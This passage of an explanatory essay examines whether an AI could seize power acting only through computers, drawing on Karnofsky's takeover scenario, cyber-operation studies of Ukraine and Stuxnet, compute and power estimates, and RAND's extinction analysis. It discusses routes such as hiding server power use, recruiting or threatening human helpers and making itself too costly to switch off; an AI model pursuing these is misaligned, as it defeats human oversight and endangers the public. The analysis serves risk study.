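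| Design | 90% of strikes in the north | 90% of strikes in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Nine patches in the north, three in the south | 6.7 hectares | 15.6 hectares |
| Six patches in each half | 8.3 hectares | 8.3 hectares |

The tuned design loses 20% less forest than the even one if the forester is right about the lightning, but 87% more if the pattern reverses.

The tuned forest is fragile because the forester gave too little weight to a possible shock, not because of the forester's skill at optimising. A forester who thought a reversal had more than about a 19% chance would prefer the even design, and a more intelligent planner might estimate that chance better. The forester can also be more cautious about large losses. Mark Newman, Michelle Girvan and Doyne Farmer showed in 2002 that such caution makes disastrously large fires much less likely, although the forest then loses a little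 more on average.

Nobody can give the right weight to a shock they haven't thought of. General reserves, such as cash or spare days in the schedule, help against many such shocks. But reserves look wasteful while everything goes as expected, so a planner that optimises hard for expected conditions will tend to cut them.

### Harder tasks

A planner that becomes more reliable may also attempt harder things. Suppose a chain of *n* steps, each with success rate *p*, is worth an amount proportional to *n* if it succeeds. Its expected value is then proportional to *n* × *p*^*n*, so a planner that maximises expected value should choose *n* = −1/ln(*p*). A plan of that length succeeds with probability 1/e, or about 37%, whatever the value of *p*.

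The best plan has about 20 steps when each step is 95% reliable, and about 1,000 when each step is 99.9% reliable. The better planner makes a fiftieth as many mistakes per step and achieves far more, but 63% of its plans still fail, which is about the same share as for the less reliable planner.

The planner will be more careful if failure causes losses. If a failed plan loses as much as it would have gained by succeeding, the best plans succeed about 73% of the time, again for any value of *p*. But if a longer plan is worth no more than a short one, a better planner fails less often. For example, a hospital needs its emergency generator to start, and gains nothing from a longer plan for starting it.

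How much ambition matters in practice probably depends on who suffers when a plan fails and who sets the limits. The planners of Eagle Claw added men until they had used up much of their spare helicopter capacity. Airlines carry roughly ten times as many passengers as in the early 1970s, but fewer people die in their crashes in a typical year. A flight is still much the same task, and regulators don't let airlines use better engines to justify riskier flying, so airline accidents have fallen in total as well as per flight.

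### What evidence would settle the argument?

Researchers could test whether greater intelligence reduces surprises on a fixed task by giving planners of different ability the same job, equipment and time. The planners would have to write down their predictions first, so that they could not claim afterwards to have expected everything.

Figure's home trials came close to this test. Both versions of the model did the same chores, and the one with more training failed less. But the company counted failures, which are not the same as surprises. A planner that gives its plans a 50% chance of success and fails half the time has forecast accurately. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to record both how often the plans succeeded and how well the planners predicted this.

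The total number of surprises is harder to measure, because somebody has to follow a whole operation for years, including its new projects and any problems it passes on to suppliers or neighbours. Recording how difficult each task was would also help. If failures stay level while tasks get harder, the likely explanation is that the operation is taking on more ambitious work. If one kind of failure becomes rarer on the same tasks while another becomes more common, the improvement may have moved the risk.

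The optimiser's curse should produce a different pattern, in which chosen plans fall further short of their estimates when the planner has compared more candidates. The AI-run shops and cafés can't yet provide the records needed to test for this, because they have operated for less than a year and some have changed their AI model during that time.

A single breakdown that a planner had ruled out would disprove the claim that it could avoid all surprises, but no record of success could prove that claim. A planner that meets a surprise on 1% of its jobs still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 in a row without one, and the next job may be different from all of them.

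## Could an AI avoid the physical world by acting only through computers?

A very capable AI might avoid most physical surprises by choosing plans with few physical steps. Some businesses work almost entirely on computers, and an AI could earn money online in the same way. It could also break into other people's systems, and pay or persuade people to do anything that needs hands. Some writers on AI risk believe that an AI could gain enormous power this way before it had any robots or factories.

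How much such an AI would rely on the physical world depends on its aim. If it only wants to do damage, for example by wiping a company's files, it may need access for just a few minutes. To gain influence over the company's decisions, it has to keep its own servers running and people cooperating for months. To hold power, it has to stay in control even when people try to stop it, which could mean securing electricity, chips and repairs for decades.

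### From the internet to a headquarters

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay by the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky on Cold Takes, describes this route for AIs no smarter than people. He assumes that they can do anything a person can do from a computer, and that they work together against humanity. He discusses why they might do so in other essays.

Their strength would come from their numbers. In his example, training the first such AI takes 10^30 calculations, and running one copy takes 10^14 calculations per second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^30/10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Equivalently, it could run 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could make money by trading or inventing things, and rent more servers with it. They could also exploit security holes and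 recruit human allies through deception, threats or promises.

Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. But people on another planet would have their farms and power stations out of reach, while the AIs would run on servers that people could switch off. He accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, but argues that they would set up one or more "AI headquarters", perhaps on land bought by human allies, where they could run servers and factories and build military equipment. So even the AIs in his digital scenario would end up acting in the physical world.

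*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes a similar case about an AI far more intelligent than people. In the book's fictional scenario, an escaped AI obtains money online and relies on human workers until it has robots to replace them. Both works claim that an AI could put off the physical steps until it had enough money and connections to manage them, not that it could do without the physical world for good.

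### Why software is easier to plan for

The best technical argument for acting only through computers is that software can be copied exactly. An AI can predict how a program will behave by running a copy of it, whereas predicting how a pump will behave requires a model, which will be slightly wrong. If the version, settings, data and inputs are the same, the copy will nearly always do what the original does, so there is almost no reality gap.

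Testing is also easier on a computer. A failed test on a copy of a system leaves the original intact, and the tester can restore the copy and try again thousands of times overnight. If a method works 3,000 times in a row, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts under those conditions. A chip plant, by contrast, can take weeks to detect one small improvement. Skills also spread more easily, because once one copy of an AI has learned a task, its developers can give every other copy the same skill. The laser builders whom Collins studied had to visit or telephone one another to share theirs.

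This advantage applies to a program the planner has a copy of, but less to an organisation that uses the program. A company's live system also has private settings, unusual combinations of software, backups, and employees who may notice something odd. Suppose a method always works on the copy, but there is a 30% chance that the live system differs in some way that makes it fail. The method has a 70% chance of working, and another million tests on the copy won't change that. To do better, the planner has to learn more about the live system, which takes time and may reveal what the planner is doing.

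Trading has a similar problem. An AI can test a strategy on years of recorded prices, but those prices don't reflect how other traders would react to its orders.

### Why cyber operations often disappoint

Governments have been trying to gain power through other people's computers for decades, and their results are the best evidence of how well this works. Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* that such operations are usually too slow, too weak or too unreliable to achieve much. The attacker has to find a weakness in a system somebody else designed, exploit it without being noticed, and keep control long enough to produce the intended effect. If the victims discover the intrusion, they can delete the malicious software and fix the weakness.

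According to Maschmeyer, this forces attackers to trade off three things:

- Speed is the time from the start of an operation to its effects.
- Intensity combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets there are.
- Control covers both the system under attack and the effects of the attack.

A hurried attacker has less time to study the target and makes more mistakes. Breaking into more systems gives more people a chance to notice the attack. Precise effects require longer preparation and usually fewer targets. Maschmeyer tested these claims on five operations against Ukraine, which he attributes to Russian-sponsored groups.

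| Target or name | Preparation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2–3 months | Staff restored the system from backups before election day |
| Power grid in western Ukraine, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost electricity, for up to six hours |
| Power grid in Kyiv, 2016 | 31 months, including the earlier 19 | Staff restored electricity within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Malware destroyed data on a huge scale and spread beyond its targets |
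| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | A small disruption that stayed under control |

The two attacks on the grid show how much the attackers didn't know about their targets. In 2015, the hackers spent 14 months learning to operate the grid's equipment after they had found a weakness in its control software. They also needed luck, because the power companies had found signs of the intrusion months before the attack and hadn't acted on them. Employees then undid the attack by switching to manual control. In 2016, the hackers used more advanced software that could in theory have damaged machinery, but some of their commands were nonsense because they had missed a detail of how the equipment handled network addresses. The staff had learned from the year before and switched to manual control much faster.

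NotPetya, the exception, measurably affected Ukraine's economy and is the only one of the five that Maschmeyer credits with significantly affecting the balance of power. He attributes its enormous scale to its makers losing control of the malware, which spread by itself and caused damage they had not intended. An attacker who wanted only to do damage might not mind this, but one who wanted to take over a working economy would be destroying some of what it hoped to control.

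Five operations are a small sample, and the same group carried out four of them. The trade-off also applies to an attacker of fixed ability. A more capable AI could study a target and write code faster, so it might gain speed, intensity and control at once. It might have needed far less than 14 months to understand the grid's equipment and might have caught the mistake with the addresses. It would have had more trouble with the switches that employees operated by hand. The 2015 attack also depended on an employee opening an attachment to an email about Ukraine's railways, which a clever attacker can make more likely but can't ensure.

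In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, Healey (2022) objected that the judgment that cyber operations are of limited use left out several important factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that states can use cyber operations in many situations, but the trade-off always applies because all such operations rely on secretly exploiting weaknesses. He added that they tend to work less well the more important and urgent the goal is. If he is right, cyber operations suit a patient AI with modest aims better than one that has to seize control before somebody switches it off.

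Maschmeyer (2023), in *A new and better quiet option?*, distinguishes three strategies of subversion: manipulation, erosion and overthrow. He concludes that cyber operations can achieve only erosion, the gradual weakening of an opponent. This fits the evidence from Ukraine, where hackers did damage but gained little influence and no lasting power. According to Ewbank's (2025) review of his later book, Maschmeyer thinks cyber operations are even more constrained than traditional subversion. One reason is that when the first plan fails, a spy can blackmail someone or force open a door, whereas a hacker can't use force on a program. But an AI acting only through computers could also send threats or offer bribes, so it wouldn't necessarily be bound by the limits of cyber operations.

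### The centrifuges behind Stuxnet

Physical damage through a computer is harder to prepare than damage to files, because the attacker can copy the control software but not the machine. Stuxnet, the worm that disrupted uranium enrichment in Iran in 2010, made centrifuges spin out of control while it showed the plant's operators recordings of normal readings. Schneier on Security's *More Stuxnet News* relays a New York Times report that the worm was a joint American and Israeli project and that Israel tested it on real centrifuges virtually identical to Iran's. The attack therefore seems to have needed a physical test site. Maschmeyer cites forensic evidence indicating that the worm took five years to develop. Even then it spread far beyond the plant, apparently by accident, and a Belarusian antivirus company discovered it.

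In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Lindsay argues that the complexity of turning code into a working weapon makes attack harder, and defence more feasible, than people generally suppose. He therefore disagrees with the popular idea that the internet gives weak countries a cheap way to attack strong ones. Langner warns in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that later attackers can learn from Stuxnet and copy its approach without a state's resources.

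Both could be right about different attacks. Stuxnet's makers wanted hidden, carefully limited damage to one guarded plant. An attacker who would accept crude damage to any poorly protected plant has an easier job, and an AI that had read every published analysis would start with an advantage. But published analyses do not describe the valves and safety devices at a new target, so somebody would still have to identify them.

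### Computers break down too

An AI that acts only through computers still runs on machines that wear out, overheat and lose power. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported that a language model's training run on 16,384 graphics processors stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of these stoppages to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

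The individual processors were fairly reliable, averaging one stoppage per processor every 5.8 years of running time. But if a system needs all *N* of its parts to work at once, and each causes a stoppage every *m* hours on average, the whole system stops about every *m*/*N* hours. With 100,000 processors of the same reliability, a run would stop every half hour.

These stoppages did little harm, because Meta's system regularly saved its progress and could restart from the last save. It spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, and engineers had to make major manual interventions only three times. Hardware failures are even less disruptive when running many copies of a finished model, since one broken processor stops only the copies that depend on it. Random hardware failure is therefore a weak objection to the idea that an AI could act only through computers, at least while technicians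 are there to replace broken parts.

Common-cause failures, in which one event disables many machines at once, are more serious. In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, shut down more than 600 government systems. It also destroyed civil servants' file storage service, which had no backup elsewhere. Two months later, a cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago halted trading on one of the world's largest futures exchanges for about ten hours. An AI could protect itself by keeping copies in several countries. Copying its files is easy, but each copy needs processors and electricity to act.

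The electricity an AI needs depends on how many copies of itself it runs. Suppose a chip does 10^15 calculations per second and uses one kilowatt, including cooling, which is roughly the best a leading AI chip of 2023 could manage. Each chip could run ten of Karnofsky's AIs. His 300 million copies would need 30 million chips and 30 gigawatts, about the output of 30 large nuclear reactors. Chips ten times as efficient would cut this to three gigawatts.

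That much power consumption would be hard to hide. Karnofsky suggests that a huge population of AIs could live in a relatively small space, perhaps underground, but they would still need power lines and a way to get rid of the heat. RAND, an American research organisation, reported in November 2025 that data centres in the United States were already struggling to find enough reliable electricity. A hidden population of 100,000 copies is easier to imagine, because it would need only ten megawatts and could rent space in ordinary data centres, but it would lose the advantage of numbers. To reach hundreds of millions, the AIs would probably have to run openly, on computers that people had chosen to give them.

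### Hiring people

The easiest way for an AI to act on the physical world without a robot is through hired workers, who already do physical work for Luna, the AI that manages a shop in San Francisco. Karnofsky points out that nobody has to appear in person to rent server time, and that an AI could sign a contract digitally and pay by bank transfer. Workers have no reason to refuse a job that looks like ordinary business, and a builder fitting out a data centre doesn't usually ask what will run there.

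Workers are also slower than software and make their own decisions. A server delivery takes days, and a worker may install the wrong part or, like Luna's clerk, ignore a request that seems pointless. Workers' judgment can help the AI when they know better, but a plan that relies on people still has the delays and errors of physical work. These errors are harder to catch if the AI conceals its purpose, because workers who don't know what a building is for can't point out that it has the wrong cooling system. The helicopter pilots of 1980 similarly could not question forecasters they never met.

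Some jobs would need people who knew what they were part of. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these helpers has a 1% chance per month of telling the authorities. With five helpers, the secret would last a year about 55% of the time, but with 50 it would last only about once in 400 attempts. A skilled manipulator might improve these odds by choosing more loyal helpers or threatening them. But threats give people a reason to seek protection, and Maschmeyer notes that the strain of undercover work can lead even trained spies to behave erratically or change sides.

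AI agents reached real outside systems several times in 2026. In one British test, though, a human maintainer rejected the code an agent submitted.

An AI might avoid hiring people by taking over machines that already exist. A RAND paper raises the possibility that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. It also says that existing methods for protecting them could reduce the risk if properly applied. In a separate RAND scenario, an AI controls robots, drones, and the systems that run water and power supplies. Such machines could do a lot of damage but would be less useful for building anything, because today's robots still struggle with unfamiliar objects and need people to charge and repair them.

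### Surviving without people

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the most extreme use of these methods. Michael Vermeer, who led the research, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. The team started from the hypothesis that no scenario would show AI to be conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered.

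They concluded that nuclear war would most likely leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. They considered engineered pandemics a plausible threat, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the AI would have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. They also found extreme global warming possible in principle, but it would require hundreds of megatons of powerful greenhouse gases, and therefore a large chemical industry that escaped international monitoring.

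Vermeer lists four things that the AI would need, and his team concluded that it would fail without all of them:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control over the key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means to launch weapons
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people

The last item, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes as surviving without human maintainers, is the hardest to meet by digital means alone. As society collapsed, the AI would lose the power stations and repair crews it depended on, and it would still have to find the survivors.

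Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, is more optimistic about how quickly machines could take over physical work. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar suggest that AIs would first make human workers much more productive by directing them, and that robots could later run factories that make more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with roughly current technology, such an industrial base might be able to copy itself about once a year.

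An industrial base that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, while one that doubles every five years grows only fourfold. To sustain an annual doubling, the supply of everything the factories need would have to double each year too. If they could make all their own parts except chips, the supply of chips would limit their growth. Chip plants take years to build and bring up to a good yield, so an annual doubling seems optimistic for the first few rounds. Later rounds might be faster if the machines learned from the earlier ones.

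RAND and Forethought disagree less than their conclusions suggest. RAND treats becoming independent of people as a major obstacle for an AI trying to destroy them. Forethought describes how companies and governments might remove that obstacle by buying robots because they are useful. This would probably happen openly and with human help, and it would involve dealing with the physical world on a vast scale.

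An AI could also rely on a stockpile for a time. Suppose 5% of its working chips fail permanently each year and nobody replaces them. About 60% would still work after ten years, and about 36% after 20 years. Since a few failed pumps or transformers could shut down a whole site much sooner, the AI would also need spare parts and something able to fit them. A stockpile might therefore keep it running through a crisis of a few months but not through decades without industry.

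Vermeer's last requirement does not apply to an AI that seeks power without aiming to kill everyone. It could leave people to run the power stations and chip plants, and pay them as their employers do now. Those workers could refuse to work or cut off its electricity, so it would have to keep enough of them cooperating. It would have an advantage if hospitals, banks and food suppliers depended on it, because anyone who switched it off would also harm themselves.
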